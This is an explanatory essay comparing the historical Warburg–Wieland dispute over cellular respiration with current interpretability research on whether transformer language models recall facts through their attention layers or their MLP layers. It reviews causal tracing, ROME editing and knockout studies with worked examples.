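The acid has two more oxygen atoms than catechol. Wieland would have expected them to come from water, as the added oxygen does when an aldehyde becomes an acid. Hayaishi tested this by putting oxygen-18, a heavy form of oxygen, in the gas in one experiment and in the water in another. The heavy atoms entered the acid only when they had been in the gas. Biochemists call enzymes of this kind oxygenases.

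A large family of oxygenases, the cytochromes P450, comes closer to what Warburg had in mind. Their haem iron binds oxygen and makes it reactive enough to attack another molecule, RH:

RH + O₂ + NADPH + H⁺ → ROH + H₂O + NADP⁺

The liver uses these enzymes to alter drugs, and the adrenal glands use them to make hormones. In 1963 Ronald Estabrook and his colleagues blocked the adrenal reaction with carbon monoxide and restored it with coloured light, as Warburg had done with respiration in yeast. Light of 450 nanometres worked best. But the reaction also needs NADPH, which gets its hydrogen from food through a dehydrogenase, so even here the cell uses both kinds of activation.

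Cells also routinely produce Wieland's hydrogen peroxide. Peroxisomes, small compartments that help to break down fats, contain a flavin enzyme that removes two hydrogen atoms from a fatty acid and transfers them directly to oxygen. This makes hydrogen peroxide, which the peroxisome's catalase destroys. Mitochondria remove the same pair of hydrogen atoms from fatty acids but send the electrons to ubiquinone, which lets the cell use some of the energy. The same removal of hydrogen can therefore involve different acceptors, and one can't tell from the oxidized fatty acid which acceptor was used.

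The main chain also occasionally leaks electrons to oxygen before they reach the oxidase, and some of them end up in peroxide. Estimates of the share of oxygen consumed this way range from about 2 per cent in isolated mitochondria, under conditions that favour the leak, to well under 1 per cent in living tissue. This is too little to support Wieland's account of respiration, but his opponents would have been wrong to say that the chain makes no peroxide.

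Plants are an exception to the cyanide test. Many of them have a second oxidase, the alternative oxidase, which takes electrons from ubiquinol and reduces oxygen to water even in the presence of cyanide or carbon monoxide. It moves no protons, so the energy is released as heat, which some arums use to warm their flowers. The enzyme contains two iron atoms, even though its resistance to cyanide seems at first to favour Wieland. These atoms are not in a haem, and cyanide does not block them. Warburg was therefore wrong to expect cyanide to block every respiratory oxidase, but this exception still supports his claim that iron reacts with the oxygen.

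### Which step, or how often?

The philosopher of biology John Beatty thinks disputes about relative significance are common in biology. In such a dispute, both sides may accept, for example, that natural selection and chance can each change a population, but disagree about how often each does so. Neither side expects one theory to cover every case.

The two oxidases in plants raise exactly this sort of question. Electrons at ubiquinol can go to either, so one can ask what share each oxidase takes. Plant physiologists estimate it from the oxygen that the plant leaves behind. Both oxidases react a little more slowly with heavy oxygen, and the difference is larger for the alternative oxidase. If D is the difference measured in a plant with both routes open, and D₁ and D₂ are the values for cytochrome oxidase alone and the alternative oxidase alone, the share f that takes the alternative route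 is:

f = (D − D₁) ÷ (D₂ − D₁)

Suppose D₁ is 18 parts per thousand, D₂ is 26 and the plant's value is 20. Then f is 2 ÷ 8, so a quarter of the oxygen goes to the alternative oxidase.

Hydrogen removal and oxygen reduction are successive steps in respiration, and every electron that travels the whole chain takes part in both. Nobody could therefore have settled the main dispute between Warburg and Wieland by working out what percentage of respiration each process accounted for.

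One can still ask how strongly each step limits the rate. In the simple model of Keilin's yeast, k₁ measures how readily food reduces cytochrome and k₂ how readily oxygen oxidizes it. When the two reactions are in balance, the rate of respiration is:

v = k₁k₂ ÷ (k₁ + k₂)

If k₁ is 1 and k₂ is 9, v is 0.9. Making the food side 10 per cent more active then raises respiration by about 9 per cent, while doing the same to the oxygen side raises it by about 1 per cent. By this measure, the food side matters roughly nine times as much. But if either k₁ or k₂ falls to zero, respiration stops. Warburg's cyanide and Szent-Györgyi's malonate had nearly this effect, so neither poison could show which step was more important. Small changes can show this, but the answer depends on how much food and oxygen the cell has at the time.

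Beatty's account therefore fits the exceptions better than the main dispute. In the chain that uses most of a mammal's oxygen, Warburg and Wieland were each right about one step and wrong about how that step connected to the rest, so it would be a mistake to say that Warburg was right about most respiration and Wieland about the remainder.

### Two direct localizations and a complex one

Bechtel and Richardson discuss the case in the chapter of *Discovering Complexity* on direct localization, in a section that the table of contents on AbeBooks lists as "Competing Models of Cellular Respiration". Warburg and Wieland had each assigned the whole of respiration to one kind of component. Biochemists replaced both claims with a complex localization, which divided respiration among dehydrogenases, carriers and an oxidase.

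The book's opening chapters, beginning with *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, treat this as a normal course for research. Scientists start with a single component because that is the simplest assumption, but it seldom holds. Bechtel and Richardson think a localization that fails can reveal as much as one that succeeds. In 1924, for example, cyanide stopped oxygen uptake but not the removal of hydrogen, which showed that Warburg's catalyst could not carry out respiration alone.

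In the same chapters, Bechtel and Richardson use an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory to explain what was wrong with Warburg's reasoning from poisons. If someone removes a resistor from a radio and it starts to hum, they might conclude that the resistor is a hum-suppressor, but they have learned only that the radio hums without it. Similarly, Warburg had learned that respiration stops when cyanide binds the iron, and took the iron to be responsible for respiration. Bechtel and Richardson suggest using several kinds of inhibition together and working out what the part contributes when the system is running normally.

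Warburg added iron to broken sea-urchin eggs, and their oxygen uptake rose. Bechtel and Richardson call this kind of experiment an excitatory study, and they warn that the extra activity may come from the experiment itself. Some of the extra uptake Warburg measured probably arose this way.

They also distinguish component systems from integrated ones. In a component system, each part works largely according to its own internal principles, so researchers can learn what it does by studying it alone. In an integrated system, the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does. The book's chapter on integrated mechanisms uses fermentation, not respiration, as its example. Buchner had attributed fermentation to a single enzyme, zymase. Later biochemists replaced zymase with a series of reactions, and then found that the series contained cycles. One step in yeast turns NAD⁺ into NADH,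 and a later step, which makes alcohol, turns it back. If the later step stops, the yeast runs out of NAD⁺ and the earlier one stops too. In *Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel notes that biochemists draw such reactions at the side of the main pathway, which makes the cycles linking them easy to overlook.

Whether the respiratory chain is integrated depends on what one wants to explain. The chain is close to a component system if the question is how electrons get from NADH to oxygen. Hatefi and his colleagues could take it apart, study each complex and put the pieces back together. The complexes depend on each other much more in an intact mitochondrion. When the cell has little ADP, protons return slowly through ATP synthase, the proton gradient builds up, and all the complexes that pump protons slow down together. Adding ADP can raise oxygen uptake several-fold. The dehydrogenases also need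 the chain to turn NADH back into NAD⁺.

Bechtel and Richardson stress that decomposition can fail because nature may not divide into separate parts. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, takes up their challenge that pathways lack the modular structure researchers assume when they study the parts in isolation. In respiration, that assumption worked well enough to find the carriers but not to explain how the cell makes ATP, which depends on an intact membrane.

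### Routes, machinery and useful errors

Lauren Ross, a philosopher of science, argues that biologists mean different things by "pathway" and "mechanism". A pathway is a sequence of steps through which one can trace something, such as a substance as enzymes convert it from one form to another. It leaves out much of how each step works, roughly as a road map leaves out how a car's engine runs. A mechanism includes more detail about the parts and how they interact.

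This helps to explain why Keilin's 1929 scheme could settle so much. It traced a pathway, although nobody yet knew how the oxidase splits an oxygen molecule. Warburg and Wieland had each described the chemistry at one end in more detail, but even a perfect description of either end would not have revealed the carriers in the middle. Still, describing the whole dispute as one about a pathway would leave out some of Warburg's best work, including his correct claim that the iron changes valency, which concerns how a particular step works.

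Douglas Allchin, a historian and philosopher of science, is more interested in what scientists learn from being wrong. He argues that showing a claim is mistaken takes as much work as showing it is right, and also produces knowledge. Bechtel cites Allchin's study of the search for A~I, the energy-rich intermediate that Slater had proposed, as a case in which researchers were looking for the wrong kind of operation. In Allchin's account, the dispute over A~I ended partly with the recognition that different processes make ATP in different ways. Chemical intermediates drive ATP production in fermentation, while the respiratory chain uses protons.

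Wieland's mistake about peroxide was productive because it drew attention to a kind of oxidation that some enzymes do carry out. His claim would have been more useful if he had said what result would count against it, instead of attributing the missing peroxide to catalase.

### When is "both were partly right" a finding?

Two theories that each make several claims will nearly always both contain some truth, so calling both right can be uninformative. It would be uninformative in the earlier dispute about where food is burned, in which Liebig said the blood and Pflüger said the cells. The blood does carry the oxygen that the cells use, but nobody had disputed that. Liebig was wrong on the question in dispute, because the burning takes place in the cells.

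Saying that Warburg and Wieland were both right is more informative if cellular respiration has distinct subtasks, someone has identified what links them, and an experiment can separate them.

Respiration can be divided into removing hydrogen and using oxygen, and this division corresponds to separate proteins in the cell. The enzyme that takes hydrogen from succinate is a different protein from the oxidase, and each can work while the other is inactive. Thunberg's muscle extract removed hydrogen with no oxygen present, and the oxidase will use oxygen if a chemist supplies reduced cytochrome c in place of food. This evidence is needed because a chemist can write any oxidation, even the burning of a candle, as a loss of electrons by one substance and a gain by another, whether or not it involves two catalysts.

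Keilin's cytochrome matters as a link because it made another way of combining the theories much less likely. After the 1924 experiments, one could have supposed that the cell activates both hydrogen and oxygen, and that the two then react directly. Both men would have been right about activation, but there would have been no chain. Szent-Györgyi also proposed a link, fumarate, but it turned out not to be a carrier in the chain.

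To separate the subtasks convincingly, one needs poisons that work in opposite ways. Cyanide alone leaves a loophole, because hydrogen removal might just be a tougher part of the same process, which survives damage that stops the rest. Malonate closes it:

| Muscle preparation with succinate | Passes hydrogen to methylene blue | Oxidizes added reduced cytochrome c |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | Yes | Yes |
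| With cyanide | Yes | No |
| With enough malonate | Hardly | Yes |

Each poison stops a different task and leaves the other running. This rules out the explanation that one task is more fragile, because that task would then fail first with both poisons. The malonate evidence covers only succinate, but electrons from other fuels reach the same oxidase, and researchers could test the dehydrogenases for those fuels separately.

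Such experiments can also mislead. Bechtel describes how Arthur Harden and William Young excluded a sugar with two phosphate groups from the fermentation pathway because it fermented too slowly in yeast juice. The sugar is an intermediate, but preparing the juice had destroyed enzymes that yeast needs in order to use it. A part that does little by itself may be essential in the cell, so a negative result from an isolated part is much weaker evidence than a positive one.

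By these criteria, researchers had established by 1924 that respiration requires the activation of both hydrogen and oxygen, at least when succinate is the substrate. They had not yet established that the two activations are steps in one chain, because the link between them was still unknown.

### Is the verdict only hindsight?

A sceptic could say that the table was bound to make both men look right, because it breaks their theories into claims, checks these against a modern textbook, and gives each man credit for whatever matches. A generous enough reading could rescue almost any theory this way. Eighteenth-century chemists, who believed that a burning metal gives off a substance called phlogiston, would also be right if one reads "phlogiston" as "electrons".

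This is partly true, particularly of Warburg. As Kohler shows in *The Background to Otto Warburg's Conception of the "Atmungsferment"*, Warburg only gradually came to think of the respiratory enzyme as a specific protein. Saying that he was right about cytochrome oxidase in 1924 credits him with a later idea. What researchers were trying to explain also changed. Bechtel points out that they first thought of metabolism as a source of heat, and came to see it as a way of converting energy into a usable chemical form only after Karl Lohmann discovered ATP in 1929. Neither man's theory of the 1920s explained that conversion.

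The dates are the best reply. Wieland showed in 1912 that vinegar bacteria could oxidize alcohol without oxygen, and by 1924 Warburg had proposed that iron works by changing valency. Before anyone had worked out the respiratory chain, Fleisch and Szent-Györgyi used poisons and dyes that both camps already had and concluded that hydrogen and oxygen must both be activated. Wieland could have lost much of his case at the time if cyanide had stopped the dye from taking up hydrogen. No phlogiston chemist had a comparable test for electrons. In 1931 Warburg accepted that the cell must activate its fuel, though he had strong reasons not to concede it.

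This reply defends the claims about hydrogen removal and iron, but it does not show that the whole reconciliation was obvious in the 1920s. Wieland was not unreasonable to hold out after 1924, since nobody could say what the hydrogen passed through on its way to oxygen. By 1937, when Oppenheimer and Stern thought a synthesis of the two views feasible, Warburg himself had found some of the missing carriers.

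## Do language models recall facts in their attention layers or their MLP layers?

Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model will usually continue with "Seattle". It learned this association during training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers called weights. Around 2021, researchers began to attribute factual recall mainly to the MLP layers. Most later evidence still supports a large role for these layers, but attention layers also carry facts and sometimes store them. In some recent models, different tests give conflicting results about which kind of layer matters more.

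### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT models, for example, split "The Space Needle" into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". For each token's position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which it updates layer by layer.

The model does this by addition:

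new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe it as a workspace that every layer can read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

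An attention layer moves information between positions. At "of", for instance, it can give a high weight to "le" and copy some of the information held there. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately, so it can use only the information already in that position's vector and what its own weights contribute.

An attention layer also transforms what it copies, so it could in principle read "Space Needle" at one position and write "Seattle" at another. It is therefore reasonable to ask which kind of layer stores the fact.

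MLP layers have more room to store facts than attention layers. In GPT-2 XL, each MLP layer expands a vector of 1,600 numbers to 6,400, then shrinks it back to 1,600. This takes about 20 million weights per layer, compared with about 10 million for attention. If all these weights stored facts equally well, about two-thirds of the facts would be in the MLP layers.

Researchers mostly use two methods to find out what a component does. In a knockout, also called ablation, they switch the component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how much worse the model performs. In activation patching, they copy internal values from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes. A knockout can show that the model depends on a component without revealing what the component contributes. If patching changes the answer, the copied values carry useful information, but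 researchers still have to find which weights produced it.

### MLP layers as a memory

Mor Geva, Roei Schuster and their colleagues gave the case for MLP layers its usual form in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer.) Leaving out some constants, the output of such a layer for an input vector x is:

MLP output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

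Each k is a vector called a key, and x·k measures how well the input matches it. The function f lets strong matches through and suppresses weak ones. When a key matches, the layer adds its corresponding v, called a value, to the residual stream.

Suppose one key matches vectors that represent the Space Needle, and its value v makes "Seattle" more likely. If the match is 3, the layer adds 3v. If the text is about the Eiffel Tower and the match is −1, f turns the match into zero and the layer adds nothing. A real layer usually spreads a fact over many keys, but it works the same way.

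Geva and her colleagues noticed that this formula is almost identical to that of an earlier kind of network designed to look things up in memory. They proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text and its value represents the tokens likely to come next. Researchers still use this interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, treats the MLP layer as a module for retrieving knowledge.

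The formula shows only that an MLP layer could act as a memory for facts, because it applies to every MLP layer, including one with random weights. To find out whether MLP layers do store facts, researchers had to intervene in a working model.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing. For the Space Needle it works like this:

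1. Run the model on the normal prompt and record its internal values.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore a chosen internal value to what it was in the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that value carried information about the answer.

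The effect of restoring a value is:

effect = P(Seattle, noise, value restored) − P(Seattle, noise)

In an example from a later paper by Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some MLP outputs raised it to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399, or about 43 per cent of the drop caused by the noise.

Meng and colleagues averaged such effects over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the whole vector at the last token of the subject (here "le") at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more than the MLPs at the end of the prompt.

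"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention layers later copy the result to the end of the prompt.

A further experiment supported this. They restored a vector at the subject but held the MLP outputs there at their noisy values, which they called severing the MLP layers. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, so these layers evidently influence the answer through the MLP layers that follow. Severing the attention layers instead did not weaken the effect in this way.

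This is good evidence that information about the answer passes through the MLP layers. But the experiment changed the model's temporary values, not its weights, so it can't show where the fact is stored. Meng and colleagues tried to test that by editing the weights.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Their method, ROME, changes one matrix of weights in one MLP layer. It first finds the key, k*, that the layer produces for "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random pieces of preceding text. It then searches for a value, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris". In its simplest form, the change to the matrix W is:

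W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ ÷ (k*ᵀk*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives v*, as intended. A key at right angles to k* gives the same result as before. Real keys overlap, so ROME also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit the damage to other facts.

On a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8 per cent afterwards. Ordinary further training on the new fact reached 99.6 per cent, and 82.1 per cent when the question was reworded, so this result alone isn't very impressive. Meng and colleagues also used a harder test, with false statements that would not have appeared in the model's training data. They report that ROME's edits generalized to other wordings and left unrelated facts largely unchanged, while the other methods they tried fell short on one or the other. This would be surprising if MLP layers were a poor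 place to put facts.

Still, researchers may be able to write a fact into a different place from where the model had stored it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection between the two locations on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already recalled correctly. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where causal tracing locates that fact.

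Tracing results did not predict editing success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME scored 99 per cent on average at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The effect of layer choice therefore probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But this further weakens the evidence from editing. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. The edit may add a new association that overrides the old one.

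Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. That fits some of these results, but the edits also worked at layers 1 and 25, which are not in the middle.

Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. They gave the model the noisy name, and the edit had to make it produce the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing now predicted editing success to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose.

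These results provide little evidence about attention, because Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLP layers. The same limitation applies to a check in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), where causal tracing gave the first MLP layer of a two-layer toy model a higher score than the second. Comparing MLP layers with each other can't show that attention layers matter less.

### Retrieving the fact and delivering the answer

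When a GPT model processes "le", it can use only that token and the ones before it. The word "city" comes later, so the model can't yet tell whether the question will be about the Space Needle's city, height or architect. It can retrieve several facts at "le", but it can only select the relevant one at a later token.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and other colleagues found that recall happens in three steps. First, early MLP layers add many related attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Then information about the relation, here "is in the city of", reaches the last position. Finally, later attention layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's position.

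To study the enrichment, they converted the vector at the subject's last token into a list of the words it most strongly suggests, and measured what share were related to the subject. This share fell when they knocked out early MLP layers. To study the extraction, they stopped the last position from drawing on the subject's position at particular layers and checked whether the model could still answer.

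On this account, attention both delivers the answer and helps produce it. An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can each pick out different information. Geva and her colleagues found that the weights of some heads encode associations between subjects and attributes. The MLP layers may have made "Seattle" available at "le", but a head that attends to "Space Needle" can also contribute to the prediction of "Seattle" from its own weights.

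Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that models recall a fact by adding up several contributions, none of which has to identify the answer on its own. Some attention heads respond mainly to the subject and promote many things associated with it, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Some respond mainly to the relation and promote, for example, cities in general. Other heads combine both kinds of information, and MLP layers contribute too.

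Invented numbers show how this works, and why it makes knockouts hard to interpret. The model adds up a score for each candidate and then converts the scores into probabilities:

| Contribution | Seattle | Paris | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| From the relation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The Space Needle opened in 1962, so the subject promotes that answer too. If these are the only candidates, the totals give "Seattle" a probability of about 79 per cent. Removing either contribution lowers it to about 47 per cent, a loss of 32 points. Removing both lowers it to 33 per cent, a loss of 46 points, which is less than the 64 points the two separate losses add up to. Adding up the losses from separate knockouts therefore doesn't give each component's share of the fact.

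### Could attention layers store the facts instead?

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied a transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer. Its input contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and it must produce the right answer. They proved that some choice of weights does this for every fact if either the attention layer or the MLP layer has roughly as many weights as there are facts, up to logarithmic factors.

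A simpler calculation shows why both can work. A single matrix can store a list of facts if one adds a term for each:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

Here each k stands for a question and each v for its answer, all of length 1. Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁ plus interference from the other facts. If the vectors point in random directions in a space of d dimensions, any two typically overlap by about 1/√d. When we compare the result with a possible answer, each of the other facts typically adds an error of about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. These errors partly cancel, so N facts produce a total error of about √N/d.

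The right answer scores about 1, so the model can recognize it as long as √N/d is well below 1, which means N is well below d². The matrix has d² weights, so the number of facts it can hold grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The calculation is the same for attention and MLP layers.

The theorem shows that attention weights could store facts, but not that training makes them do so. A large model also has many layers, and it needs its attention weights for other tasks, such as grammar. But the theorem removes one argument for MLP layers, that attention layers are the wrong kind of component to store facts. It also makes it plausible that different models store facts differently.

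### Seventeen models and three tests

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, looked for such differences in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model, they used 100 factual sentences that it completed correctly and focused on the subject's last token.

They began with causal tracing. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect, much as Meng and colleagues had found. (One paper calls layer 15 of 48 "middle" and the other calls it "early".) In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models based on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. In one Qwen model, that effect was mostly in the fourth layer.

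They then severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

This test points to the MLP layers in all four models. In the DeepSeek model, severing attention made essentially no difference.

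In their last test, Choe and colleagues knocked out the attention or MLP output in five neighbouring layers by setting it to zero, then took the 50 tokens that the model ranked highest for the subject. They measured the share of these tokens that were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early MLP layers greatly reduced this share in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the small Qwen and DeepSeek models, knocking out early attention layers also greatly reduced it.

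Choe and colleagues trust the knockout more because, they argue, information can bypass a severed attention layer, so severing underestimates attention. This is possible, but it is also possible that the early attention layers carry the subject's name, not the facts about it. Restoring them would then supply the name that later MLP layers need to retrieve "Seattle", and knocking them out would remove it. Attention would look important in both tests without storing the fact, and severing the MLP layers would still remove most of the effect.

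If early attention is needed only to join pieces such as "Need" and "le", it should matter less for subjects that are a single token. In a follow-up test, they repeated the tracing with 100 such subjects, and the difference between the models remained, which counts against this idea. But attention at a position can also draw on that position itself, so it could still be passing on the name.

The knockout also measures more than the right answer. For the Space Needle, it might count "tower" as well as "Seattle". The test for closeness in meaning is somewhat arbitrary too. "Combat" and "fight" pass with a similarity of 0.71, while "movie" and "cinema" just fail with 0.68.

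The difference between families isn't consistent either. In GPT-2 Large, early attention layers had a large effect in the tracing test, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B, knocking them out clearly reduced the share of related words. The DeepSeek models aren't independent support for the Qwen result, because they are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further, and the one based on LLaMA behaved like LLaMA.

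Choe and colleagues compared the width of the MLP layers, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary, but none of these explained the differences. Qwen and LLaMA, for example, use the same type of attention.

### Removing both kinds of layer

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) wanted a signal that would warn of false statements while a model is writing. They knocked out attention layers, MLP layers, or both together, seven neighbouring layers at a time. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions that the models could already answer.

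They measured the damage as:

damage = log P(answer, normal model) − log P(answer, layers removed)

For the comparison between components they give a single set of figures, without separating the models. The last column assumes natural logarithms:

| Removed | Damage | The answer becomes less likely by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 9.588 | 15,000 |
| Attention layers | 3.859 | 47 |
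| Both | 8.437 | 4,600 |

Removing MLP layers did far more damage than removing attention layers, though the effect of removing attention was not negligible. Removing either kind hurt predictions of factual words more than predictions of words such as "the" and "of".

Removing both kinds of layer did less damage than removing the MLP layers alone, although the damage should have been about 13.4 if the two contributed independently. One possible reason is that, without the MLP layers, the attention layers receive inputs unlike anything in training and add misleading information. Removing the attention layers too would prevent this. If this explanation is right, part of the 9.588 comes from disrupting the model rather than from losing stored facts.

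These figures also can't show what early attention does in Qwen, because Ryu and colleagues left the first eight layers (0 to 7) out of their search. They expected those layers to deal mostly with general features of language. The excluded layers include the fourth, where Choe and colleagues found attention highly concentrated in a small Qwen model.

### Recognizing a landmark too late

A knockout shows what a model loses without a component. Researchers can also supply the component's output to a model that seems to lack that output. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Too Late to Recall* with vision-language models, which combine a language model with a component that processes images.

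A vision-language model asked to name the city in a photograph of the Space Needle must first recognize the landmark and then recall where it is. Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 vision-language models with text-only counterparts, counting only questions where the model had correctly identified the subject of the picture. Eleven of the 14 still recalled fewer facts than their counterparts. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, answered 28 per cent of the questions, while the language model it was built on answered 44 per cent.

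They suspected that some of these models recognize the subject too late for the early MLP layers to recall facts about it. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from the vectors at each layer. In three LLaVA models, the classifiers did badly until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no recall, they did well from the early layers.

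They then tested patching on 100 questions per LLaVA model, all of which the model got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. Copying early MLP outputs from the text-only model, which had been given the subject's name, into the vision-language model corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average. Copying them to random positions corrected 16 per cent, and copying the vision-language model's own later vectors back into earlier layers corrected 13 per cent.

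This is fairly strong evidence that early MLP outputs contain information the LLaVA models need and don't produce properly from a picture. But nearly two-thirds of the answers stayed wrong, and the success at random positions suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on putting the information in the right place. Venhoff and colleagues didn't copy attention outputs for comparison, although a separate analysis suggested that early attention layers also matter for recall in the text-only models.

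Asking the model to reason in words before answering also helped sometimes. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 28 to 37 per cent, while its text-only counterpart rose only from 44 to 45, so the gap halved. We would expect this if recognition comes too late, because once the model has written "Space Needle", the name enters at the first layer like any other text and the early layers can use it. But the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B did one point worse, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to its less structured answers.

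## Could both accounts of fact recall be partly right, as the two theories of respiration were?

Both accounts are probably partly right, at least for models that generate text from left to right. In the best-supported account, attention and MLP layers carry out successive steps in recalling a fact, much as dehydrogenases and the oxidase do in respiration. But there is also evidence that the layers make separate contributions that add up, and that models have backup routes to the same fact. No one has yet identified a link between the steps as clearly as Keilin identified cytochrome.

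### Five ways two claims can be related

When two groups credit the same function to different components, their claims can be related in at least five ways. Respiration has an example of each:

| Relation | Example from respiration | What it would mean for fact recall |
|---|---|---|
| Successive steps | Dehydrogenases remove hydrogen, and the oxidase later passes its electrons to oxygen | One kind of layer produces something that the other needs |
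| Contributions that add up | Two oxidases in a plant share the electrons | Each kind of layer makes "Seattle" somewhat more likely by itself |
| Redundant routes | A plant's alternative oxidase keeps working when cyanide blocks the main one | Either kind of layer can supply the answer if the other fails |
| Different answers for different systems | Animals' oxidase takes electrons from cytochrome c, and that of some bacteria takes them from ubiquinol | MLP layers store facts in one model and attention layers in another |
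| One claim is wrong | Liebig thought the blood burned the food, but the cells do | One kind of layer only looks important because of how researchers tested it |

Warburg and Wieland had mainly described successive steps. Several of these relations can hold at once, as they do in plants.

### What single and double knockouts would show

Suppose a model with both kinds of layer working gives "Seattle" a score 4 points higher than any other answer. The table shows how many points it would lose in three simple cases:

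| Arrangement | Attention knocked out | MLP knocked out | Both knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive steps, both necessary | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two contributions of 2 points each | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Redundant routes, either one enough | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Subtracting the two single losses from the double loss distinguishes the cases. The result is −4 for successive steps, 0 for additive contributions and +4 for redundant routes.

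Knocking out only one kind of layer at a time can make its role look too small or too large. If the two kinds are redundant routes, neither knockout has any effect, so a researcher might conclude that neither kind matters. If they are successive steps, each knockout removes the whole lead, so two laboratories that each tested only their own favourite component would each have good evidence that it does everything, as Warburg did with cyanide.

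A weak knockout makes this worse. If each knockout only halves the output of its step, and the score is proportional to the product of the two outputs, either knockout alone lowers the score from 4 points to 2, the same loss as in the additive case. Halving both steps leaves 4 × ½ × ½ = 1 point, a loss of 3, so only the double knockout distinguishes the two cases. On a logarithmic scale, however, these successive steps would look exactly additive, because halving the score twice lowers its logarithm by twice as much as halving it once.

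Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three arrangements AND, ADDER and OR gates. They tested all three in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For AND gates, removing two connections into the same component did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did very little, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined connections with the same function, whereas the AND gates usually joined connections with different functions. The task requires the model to find a name in the sentence, not to recall a fact, so the results show only that all three arrangements can occur in a language model.

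The figures from Ryu and colleagues fit none of the three cases, because removing both kinds of layer did less damage than removing the MLP layers alone.

### Evidence for successive steps

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the serial account with Michael Jordan. An MLP layer combines his two names and retrieves facts such as his sport, which an attention head carries to the end of the prompt. In a longer version, early attention layers first bring the parts of the name together, so the order is attention, MLP, attention.

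A transformer's design allows only attention to move information from "Space Needle" to the end of the sentence, so the claim that MLP layers carry out all of recall is wrong for any prompt that continues after the subject.

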